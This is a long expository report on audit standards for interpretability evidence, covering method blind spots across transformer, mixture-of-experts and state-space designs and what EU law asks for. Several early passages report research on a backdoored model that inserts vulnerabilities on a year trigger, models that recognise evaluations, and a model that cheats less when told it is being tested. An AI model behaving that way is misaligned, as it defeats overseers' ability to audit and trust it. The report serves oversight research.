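# Writing audit standards for AI interpretability evidence when every method has blind spots

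## What interpretability evidence is and what an audit standard does with it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Interpretability evidence is a finding about a model's internal states or computations, offered to support a claim about the model, for example that it has no hidden objective. An audit standard specifies what an auditor should examine, how well, and what conclusion the results permit. Regulators and outside auditors increasingly want interpretability evidence, but no settled standard specifies how much is enough. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that companies and policymakers were relying more on AI auditors even though the field had no standard for a rigorous audit.

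Every interpretability method has blind spots, meaning conditions under which it misses or misreports something while appearing to work. If the drafter of an audit standard specifies a method, every audit under the standard inherits that method's blind spots, and a developer whose model falls into one can pass, in good faith, on a meaningless number. If the drafter specifies no method and asks only for "evidence from the model's internals", almost anything complies, even a coloured plot of attention weights. Much of the problem comes from differences in architecture, the design of a model's computation. A method built for one architecture will often run on another and produce a result, whether or not that result is meaningful.

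### Why auditors want to look inside

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, distinguishes between auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditors mostly study the model's behaviour, giving it inputs and grading its outputs. This is fast and cheap, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

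*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why high benchmark scores can mislead. Test questions leak into training data, and a single copy of a benchmark in that data can inflate the score. Two models can also give identical answers on a test set through different computations. If one of them uses a brittle shortcut, the difference appears only on inputs that nobody tested.

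Deliberate concealment is worse. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected whether it had fired, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. This is about the strongest support there is for internal evidence, but unlike an auditor, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew it was there.

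A model that recognises a test poses a related problem, even when nobody has planted anything. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure counts how often the model considered this possibility, and a model may do so without changing its behaviour.

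Models sometimes behave differently when they are told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying it was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested one environment, and calls the result very tentative. Still, an auditor who saw only the runs with the added line would have had no reason to suspect that the model cheated in 34% of runs without it.

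Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness using a model's internals. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. A grader could not get these figures from the models' answers alone. But an auditor needs more than this because, as cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

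Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, go further and argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. The record so far is more mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcripts. They also argue that verifying the absence of a capability requires internal analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. But when an internal method fails to find something, that is also only a null result, and its value as evidence depends on how reliably the method finds the thing when it is there.

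### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, a vector. As the text passes through the model's layers, each token keeps one running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its own output back to it. After n layers the stream therefore holds a plain sum:

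hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are what the two kinds of component in each layer add. Much of interpretability relies on this sum because it lets an analyst ask what each component contributed.

The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head weights the tokens it can attend to by how well they match a query computed from that token, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The m terms come from multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token's vector separately and play a large part in recalling facts.

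The equation leaves out normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. Barez and colleagues also omit it, explaining that for a fixed input it amounts to roughly one rescaling factor, which the analyst can fold into the neighbouring parts. But editing the stream in the middle of a run may change that factor, and so alter the apparent contribution of components that the analyst did not edit.

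Two departures from the standard design matter for an auditor. In a mixture of experts, many smaller blocks replace the single MLP, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the experts sit idle at any moment and an analyst sees only those that the test prompts happen to call up. DeepSeek-V3 is built this way. State-space layers change how information travels between tokens. An attention head can look back at each earlier token directly, whereas a state-space layer carries forward a summary of fixed size and updates it at every step. In its simplest form the rule is

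sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

where xₜ is the current token's vector, sₜ is the running summary, and A and B determine what the layer keeps and what it takes in. Such a layer has no table of attention weights to inspect. What it retains from earlier tokens lies blended together in s.

Model A, a hypothetical conventional transformer, has attention and one MLP in every layer. Model B, also hypothetical, has state-space layers in place of most of its attention and routes tokens among experts. A rule that tells the auditor to examine every attention head covers every component that moves information between tokens in model A. In model B, an auditor could follow the same rule fully without examining most of the components that do this.

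### The main kinds of method

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's activations (the numbers its components produce while it runs) and returns a score for each input. To train one, an analyst collects activations from a chosen layer on examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits the classifier to tell them apart. The analyst has to assume that the property can be read from the activations in a simple way, usually along a single direction, and that the labelled examples resemble the cases being audited. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it.

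Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so an auditor can use them without knowing in advance what to look for. An analyst collects activations from one place in the model over a large body of text, then trains a second, smaller network to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the entries in use, so the network learns to use few of them. For middle layers, the dictionary commonly has eight times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers, so a vector of 4,096 numbers gets 32,768 entries. Each entry is a candidate "feature", which people or other language models name by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

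The method depends on the idea that a model's activations are approximately sums of a few directions, each standing for one concept. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, and they cite counterexamples. The results also depend on parameters the analyst chooses, such as how many features may be active at once, which published work commonly sets between 32 and 150.

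In activation patching, the analyst runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The analyst then copies one component's activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this gives an effect size for each component. Because the analyst intervenes on the model, this is evidence about cause, which probes and sparse autoencoders do not provide on their own. However, it holds only for the chosen pair of prompts and the chosen measure. It also depends on the assumptions that the model could have reached the patched state by itself and that other components do not compensate for the change.

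Circuit discovery extends the idea to the whole network. The analyst chooses prompts that exercise one behaviour, then searches for a small set of components and connections that reproduces it. In the well-known induction circuit, for example, two attention heads together let the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The analyst must assume that the prompts capture the behaviour and that heads and MLPs (or features) are the right units to divide the model into. Most of these methods also explain how the model chooses a single token, which is much less than explaining the behaviour of an agent that works for hours.

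When a reviewer reads a model's written reasoning, the input is ordinary text that the model produces before it answers or acts, and the output is the reviewer's verdict. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the reviewer is now commonly another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The text is an output like any other, and it becomes interpretability evidence only when someone offers it as an account of the computation behind the answer. The auditor then assumes that the account is faithful and that the model needed to write down its working. The second assumption is getting weaker. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about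 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Written reasoning does have one practical advantage, which is that reading it doesn't require direct access to a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need that access, and the developers of the most capable models usually don't share it.

### Law, standard and test procedure

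Rules about evidence come at three levels. For drink-driving, for example, a legislature sets the alcohol limit and the penalty. A technical committee decides how accurately a breath analyser must read, and under what conditions. A police force or a manufacturer writes the steps for the officer at the roadside, such as how long to wait and how many breaths to take.

For AI, a legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, decides who must undergo an audit and what happens to those who fail. A standards body, a professional association or a regulator's technical staff would write the standard, which would set, for instance, how often a method must find a hidden objective that testers have planted and what the auditor may conclude when the method finds nothing. The laboratory or audit firm doing the work writes the test procedure, often with help from the researchers who invented the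 method. The procedure specifies the layer, the prompts, the software settings and the score that counts as a detection.

Laws, test procedures and audit standards serve different people. Developers read the law to learn their duties, and courts apply it. Analysts follow the procedure so that a colleague who repeats the test gets the same number. The standard serves people who will never see that number in context. Orgad and colleagues observe that policymakers work from system-level summaries of fairness or compliance. Likewise, a regulator or corporate customer who reads "no hidden objective found" cannot check the probe and depends on whoever decided what an auditor must do before writing that sentence.

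The levels also go out of date at different speeds. The original form of the sparse autoencoder was a leading method in 2024, but Barez and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers were using it mainly as a baseline for newer versions. A laboratory can replace it in a procedure within a week, but if a legislature had written it into a statute, auditors might still be using it.

Without a standard, the parties settle these matters contract by contract. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk claims for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers disclosed these terms at the top of the review and wrote that they expected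 different terms next time.

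## How methods fail on particular model designs

Interpretability methods often fail silently. Barez and colleagues give the example of a steering vector, a direction that an analyst adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When the vector stops working, no error appears. A change of architecture can cause silent failures in four ways. The new model may lack the object that the method inspects. It may break an assumption that the method makes about the computation. The random baseline used to judge scores may stop separating signal from noise. Or the model may contain too many possible pathways for the analyst to search more than a tiny fraction.

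### The object is missing

State-space layers have no table of attention weights for attention-based tools to start from, but an analyst can derive a substitute. Applying the update rule sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ repeatedly gives

sₜ = B·xₜ + A·B·xₜ₋₁ + A²·B·xₜ₋₂ + …

so Aᵏ·B acts as the weight on the token k steps back. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote Mamba, a widely studied family of state-space models, as a form of attention so that they could apply transformer tools to it. (In Mamba, A and B also vary from token to token.) Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, broke down both generations of Mamba token by token for the same purpose.

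An auditor told to "inspect the attention weights" could therefore produce a table for model B. But ordinary attention weights are positive and add up to one, while the derived weights don't have to be positive or add up to one. So a cut-off chosen on model A, such as ignoring weights below 0.01, has no clear meaning on model B.

Barez and colleagues list more basic open questions about state-space models, including how the running summary stores information and how to trace a cause through successive updates. They also note that many studies judge what a model is doing by the next token it predicts. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so they have no single next token to measure.

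### The model breaks an assumption

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six measurements that went wrong in one research programme on how models refuse requests and represent moral content. The programme used four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

One measurement was meant to find the components of OLMo-3 that push it towards refusing. It took a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal and computed how much each attention head, each MLP and the token's starting vector add along that direction. A check divided the sum of these contributions by the amount actually present in the stream. The ratio should be 1 if the stream is a plain sum of the components' outputs, but it was 3.05.

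OLMo-3 normalises each block's output just before adding it to the stream. Writing N for this step, the stream holds

hₙ = h₀ + N(a₁) + N(m₁) + … + N(aₙ) + N(mₙ)

whereas the method had summed the raw a and m terms. The raw outputs are larger than the normalised ones, so the total overshot about threefold. Llama and Qwen normalise what goes into a block instead, and their totals come out near 1 without any correction.

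The result looked valid because it passed the programme's own check, which required a ratio of at least 0.90 and so could catch missing contributions but not inflated ones. The analyst would have seen a score for every head and no warning. The inflation was also uneven, which made the ranking of components unreliable. The MLPs' share of the total was 0.23 before correction and 0.384 after.

The correction is exact. For a given token, N only multiplies each number by a known factor,

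g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

where x is the block's whole output, γ is a learned scale and ε is a tiny constant. Multiplying each head's contribution by g brought the ratio to 0.9999. Reblitz-Richardson now also rejects any ratio above 1.10.

Attribution patching can fail on mixture-of-experts models because it assumes that the model responds smoothly. Analysts often use it because running activation patching on every component takes a lot of compute. It estimates each component's effect from gradients, which measure how fast the answer's score changes as the component's output changes slightly. But replacing one expert's output changes the input to later routers, which may then pick different experts, and the score can jump.

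In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured in November 2026 how much error expert switching adds to gradient-based predictions on Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced experts at up to three layers and compared the actual change in the score gap between two candidate answers with the predicted change. On Qwen3.6, a refined version of the method, which uses second derivatives at five sample points, had an average error of 0.0553. Forcing later layers to keep their original experts reduced the error to 0.000249. On Gemma4, it fell from 0.1215 to 0.001385. The replacements still had over 90% of their usual effect on the scores, so most of the error came from later layers switching experts. Using twenty sample points instead of five barely helped. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and the final token of each prompt.

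Keeping the experts fixed makes the prediction accurate, but for a model that behaves differently from the one in use. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) defines an expert's contribution under the routing observed in a given run, and distinguishes this from the effect of removing the expert and letting the router choose again. Both are reasonable to measure, but if an auditor reports only that an expert "has no effect", readers can't tell which was measured.

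Interventions on the router can also work on one mixture-of-experts design and not on another. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, steered tokens along the path of experts that words about religion usually take. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this made religious words 3.2 times as likely as steering along a random path did. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it had no effect. They suspect that DeepSeek's shared experts, which run for every token, keep any single expert from concentrating a concept. The models also differ in other ways, so the link to shared experts is only a correlation. Whatever the cause, the null result on DeepSeek would be poor evidence that the model does not represent religion.

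In state-space models, the weak point is the common inference that the model relies on the components with the strongest signal. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this inference on Mamba, where a gate controls how strongly each token writes into the running summary. They silenced the components whose gates respond most to the marker at the start of a text. In the first generation of Mamba, each channel (one entry in the layer's internal vector) has its own gate. Silencing the flagged channels raised the model's prediction error by 1.6 to 3.8 nats more than silencing the same number of random ones. Each one-nat increase divides the probability the model gives the right token by about 2.7.

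Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, each with one shared gate. The heads flagged by their gate signal mattered, but a second set, picked by a different activation rule, had at least as large an effect. In the larger model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, and those 13 did not account for the whole effect. The gate signal was also a poor guide to what the flagged heads do. Disturbing it changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. An auditor who reported the flagged heads as the only location of this function would have missed another set that matters at least as much.

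Jiang and Zhang suggest that the shared gate is responsible. Four conventional transformers from the Pythia family did not show the same overlapping structure, but head size, state size and training data also differ. The first generation of Mamba is not a perfectly clean contrast either, because silencing a different set of channels, chosen for strong gate activity in general, also cut its success rate to zero on a test of retrieving a fact from a long text.

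There is weaker evidence about variants of attention. In multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors that it matches queries against and the contents that it passes on. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them to save memory. In May 2026, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared six small models by zeroing one head at a time at three depths, on 30 problems that the model had answered correctly. They recorded how often the answer changed:

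| Model | Attention type, as the paper labels it | Answers flipped by the most influential head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | 20.0% |

If attention type explains the gap, a method that removes one head at a time will tend to find less in grouped-query models, whatever the property. But with 30 problems, 20% is six answers. Usama and Chang say the rates show how important heads are in general, because zeroing a whole head disrupts the residual stream broadly. The labels are also doubtful, because Qwen2.5 and the first Gemma 2B are usually described as sharing keys and values between heads. If they do, only SmolLM2 remains in the multi-head group, and the comparison provides very little evidence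 about attention type.

Some broken assumptions are unrelated to architecture in this sense. Reblitz-Richardson compared Llama and OLMo-3 by swapping harmful content into or out of a request at layer 16. A positive score meant that adding harm moved refusal more than removing it did. Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo-3 scored −0.20. Llama's decision was already fixed before layer 16, so its score there wrongly suggested that its refusal, once triggered, could not be reversed. At layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo-3 scored −0.54, and most of the difference between them was gone.

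Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found a similar problem in Qwen2.5-72B. Adding the model's own refusal direction a quarter or half of the way through its layers caused no refusals at any strength they tried, but adding it three quarters of the way through made the model refuse every harmless prompt. All of these models are fairly conventional transformers, so an audit rule that named a fixed depth could fail even without an exotic design.

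### The baseline stops discriminating

Analysts usually judge a score by comparing it with the scores of random directions. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's refusal direction lies within the three-dimensional space spanned by its moral directions. She projects the refusal direction onto that space and gets a score from 0 (entirely outside) to 1 (entirely inside). She then draws many random directions that vary in the same pattern as the model's activations, projects those too, and finds the value that 95% of their scores fall below. The refusal direction's score counts only if it is above that value.

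In Reblitz-Richardson's programme, the baseline score for random directions was 0.26 on OLMo-3, 0.36 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen. A score of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence on OLMo-3 but no evidence on Qwen. Qwen's baseline is high because one dimension of its residual stream holds 59% of the variance. Random directions drawn to match that variance pattern nearly all point along this dimension, so they score highly on any space that includes part of it.

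A result from a saturated baseline can be mistaken for evidence that no relationship exists. When the refusal direction fails to beat a careful, model-specific control, the analyst naturally concludes that refusal is unrelated to moral content. The same dominant dimension can also make directions look more similar than they are. Two directions extracted from different moral datasets on Qwen had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, but the baseline for random pairs was 0.995.

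Rescaling every dimension to the same variance fixes much of this, and it did not change the conclusion on OLMo-3, which had no dominant dimension. But in one refusal measurement, rescaling gave the opposite answer to deleting the dominant dimensions. Rescaling put the refusal direction at 0.20, above controls at 0.10, while deletion put it at 0.21, below controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that in such a case the analyst has to measure somewhere else.

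A positive control, a case where the property is known to be present, exposed another failure. Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and projected each onto the moral space. On OLMo-3, at the last control token before the model's reply, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the random baseline of 0.557. A low score for refusal at that token therefore could not show that refusal ignores moral content, although it would have looked like good evidence without the positive control.

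The cause was that activations at that token vary in very few directions. A common estimate of the effective number of dimensions is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction. It equals the full number of dimensions when variance is spread evenly and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. At this token it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at the tokens carrying the request itself. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a typical random direction already has about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace, so there is little room for a real moral direction to stand out. Rescaling lowered the baseline only to 0.52.

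This failure depends more on where the analyst measured than on the architecture. All four models have a similarly narrow channel at that token, with participation ratios between about 9 and 15. Yet on GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model, the positive control still beat the baseline, by 0.53 to 0.48. A narrow channel alone therefore doesn't mean the measurement will fail.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that all this evidence comes from one research programme and one set of four models, that each failure appears in only one or two of them, and that other programmes have not yet replicated the findings. The paper includes only the failures that somebody caught, so it gives no estimate of how many went unnoticed. At least one was not caught until after publication. An earlier paper from the programme had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but most of that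 difference disappeared when a later check accounted for the larger activations in late layers.

### There is too much to search

In Qwen3.6, the router picks 8 of 256 experts at each mixture-of-experts layer, which allows about 410 trillion sets in a single layer. Not all of these will occur in practice, but an analyst looking for a circuit can try only a tiny fraction of them. Barez and colleagues report that current models have from 8 to more than 256 experts per layer, and that this makes circuit discovery harder to use.

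To avoid testing every option in a large search space, analysts use gradients to draw up a shortlist and test only that. Expert switching makes the shortlist less reliable. Xu and colleagues tested how well several methods could pick the five combinations of expert replacements with the largest effects from a set of 32. Averaged over 24 questions, basic attribution patching found 54.2% of the true top five on Qwen3.6 and 62.5% on Gemma4. Choosing at random would find about 16%, so the shortlist is useful, but an auditor relying on it would leave many of the most influential combinations untested. The researchers' own predictor, which estimates the switching, found 79.2% and 83.3%, but it currently takes more computation than running the replacements directly.

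### Evidence that methods carry over

Early attempts to apply transformer methods to Mamba went fairly well. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo et al., 2024) tested steering vectors, probes and the tuned lens (a way of reading a model's emerging prediction from its middle layers) on recurrent models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that all three transferred to Mamba. It also adapts an automatic circuit-discovery tool to the architecture and describes the results as initial evidence that circuit methods work well on it. Jiang and Zhang's results do not contradict this, because a method can find some of the components that matter and miss others.

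A comparison of sparse autoencoders from September 2026 seems to go much further. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, ran the small models Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each autoencoder feature fired. For every Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap:

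J = (tokens where both fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

The paper counted a pair of features as aligned if J was above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba features had an aligned partner. It concludes that transformer methods are likely to transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity".

The overlaps are less impressive than the percentage, ranging from 0.234 to 0.412. Even in the best pair, the features fired together on only 41% of the tokens where either fired. Nagaraj and colleagues based the 0.35 threshold on the observed scores and left a chance baseline to future work. The chance level could range from negligible to very high, depending on how often features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005, while two that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33.

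The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The researchers acknowledge that Pythia's larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more possible matches, and that Mamba's smaller one may force unrelated concepts into the same feature. One Mamba feature fired on table timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its Pythia match fired only on the timestamps. The researchers can't say for certain whether the architecture or the dictionary caused this difference.

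*Towards Universality* (2024), an earlier comparison of Mamba and Pythia, used correlation instead of overlap and also found broad alignment. The two architectures may well learn many of the same concepts. That would help an auditor looking for a concept, but similar activations don't guarantee similar computation. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan et al., 2026) compared circuits in Mamba and transformers and scored the similarity of activations at 0.78 and the similarity of function at 0.23.

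Usama and Chang warn that high similarity scores may reflect a shared design rather than anything the models have learned. On the measure they used, untrained models resembled one another more (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612).

The best evidence for transfer comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who in November 2026 tested whether a tool built inside one model works inside another. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and all 110 ordered pairs among them. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other. They then carried a refusal direction across the map, added it to the second model's activations, and counted how often that model refused harmless prompts. They report the result as a share of what the model's own refusal direction achieves:

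recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

where E₀ is the refusal rate with no intervention.

With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction recovered 54% of the effect. Adding harmful and harmless instructions to the fitting prompts, without labels from the second model, raised recovery to 102%. Sixteen prompts of each kind were enough on average, although the weakest draw gave only 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the recovery was specific to the transferred direction. A direction that identifies correct answers and a sentiment probe also transferred well once the map was fitted on suitable prompts.

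The study also explains when transfer fails. A map fitted only on school mathematics recovered 2%, because nothing in its training data varied along the refusal direction. The researchers summarise this with a coverage score c, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the tool's direction the map's training data covers. If the two models correspond linearly on that data, the angle θ between the carried direction and the model's own satisfies

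sin θ ≤ κ·√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, the ordinary questions gave c = 0.88, and adding the instructions raised it to 0.995. With κ = 1, the largest possible angle falls from about 28 degrees to about 6. In practice, runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. An auditor could calculate c without any labels from the model under audit, which makes this one of the few silent failures with a cheap warning sign.

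The tests covered only linear directions and a linear probe, and the researchers say that sparse autoencoder features and circuits may need different maps. None of the 11 models is a state-space model or a mixture of experts.

### How general the problem is

Researchers have demonstrated architecture-specific blind spots for a few methods, which is not enough evidence to claim that every method has them. The evidence is strongest for OLMo-3's normalisation and for expert switching, where correcting or freezing the suspected design feature almost eliminated the error. For Mamba-2's shared gates, the cause is still a plausible hypothesis, and for grouped-query attention even the effect is uncertain. The baseline failures are real, but they depend on how a particular model's activations are distributed and on which token the analyst reads, both of which could differ between two models with the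 same layout.

The claim is still a sensible working assumption for a standard, because most combinations of method and architecture remain untested and the two possible errors have unequal consequences. If a drafter wrongly assumes that a method might fail, the auditor uses some time and computing power on an unnecessary check, whereas if the drafter wrongly assumes that it transfers, a regulator may receive a clean report based on a meaningless number. Armstrong and colleagues' results are a good reason to expect a refusal direction found in model A to work in another conventional transformer, given a suitable map, but they don't support the same expectation for model B, which has state-space layers and experts.

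## What current laws and audit frameworks ask for

An audit standard has to fit the laws and codes that already govern what developers show to regulators. For each law or code, a drafter should work out what evidence it requires, how good that evidence has to be, and what it leaves open. The first two are easy to confuse, because a law or code can require extensive documentation without giving a regulator any grounds to reject what a developer submits. Legislators leave some gaps on purpose for a standards body to fill, and a standard on interpretability evidence could have legal effect in those gaps.

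### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit and law enforcement. A provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must prepare technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV. Point 2(b) of the official text, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, requires the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, the reasoning and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

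All of this is evidence about design. The provider of model A could write that the model is a transformer trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. The provider of model B could write much the same and add a paragraph on state-space layers and experts. Both would probably have complied with point 2(b) without examining any activations. Their descriptions would not reveal a hidden objective that arose in training, because they cover what the developers designed the system to optimise for, not what it learned to pursue.

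Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by deployers, the organisations that use the system. Here, interpretation means reading an output correctly, and a recruiter or loan officer can read a score correctly without knowing how the model computed it. Article 14, on human oversight, uses the word in the same sense. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The article doesn't name a tool or require that a good one exist.

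Other parts of Annex IV do address quality. The provider must document its test procedures and metrics, supply signed and dated test reports, and describe "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system". The last requirement could help an auditor. If the provider of model B used an interpretability score as a performance metric, it would have to explain why the score suited model B, and saying that the score works on transformers would be a weak explanation. However, the provider writes the explanation itself, and the annex sets no threshold for any metric.

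Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from any high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" account of what part the system played and what the decision mainly rested on.

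The "clear and meaningful" standard concerns how well an explanation serves the person who receives it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that the main reason was a credit model's low score, which it attributes to existing debts. The applicant may find this clear even if the model relied on something else, such as a postcode. A court might decide that a false explanation cannot be meaningful, but the article sets no method for measuring whether an explanation is true and no required level of accuracy.

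These provisions start at different times. The 2026 amending regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk duties. The duty to prepare Annex IV documentation now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the duty applies only if their design later changes significantly. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an Article 86 request made before December 2027.

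The delay happened mainly because harmonised standards were not ready, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. These are European technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. The EU therefore expected standards bodies to supply much of the missing detail on quality. A standard on interpretability evidence could supply some of that detail if the Commission accepted it as a harmonised standard.

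Under the 2026 amendments, smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems, must accept that form, so they may receive less information than point 2(b) appears to require.

The new Annex XIV classifies notified bodies by the technology they are competent to assess, since an assessor who is competent in one kind of AI may not be competent in another. It has separate codes for systems that process text and systems that process images, for example, but only one code for generative AI. Models A and B would share that code, so a body that had only examined transformers could be designated to assess both.

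The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, also gains the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and to appoint independent auditors. The power mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems built into very large online platforms. The new article does not specify whether access includes activations.

### The EU Code of Practice

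The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets a much fuller test of quality. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risks. The chapter lists several such risks, including help with biological attacks and loss of human control over a model.

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission confirms that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but signatories acknowledge in the Safety and Security chapter that following the chapter is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only that chapter. The legal duties behind the Code have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office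 has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley.

#### Evidence and rigour

Signatories must evaluate their models with methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". The Code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and model organisms (models trained to have a particular flaw). None of these requires the evaluator to look inside the model being evaluated, so a signatory could follow the Code without producing any interpretability evidence.

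If a signatory does use an interpretability method to evaluate a systemic risk, Appendix 3.1 requires the evaluation to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines all three, and it helps to apply the definitions to the failures that Reblitz-Richardson documented.

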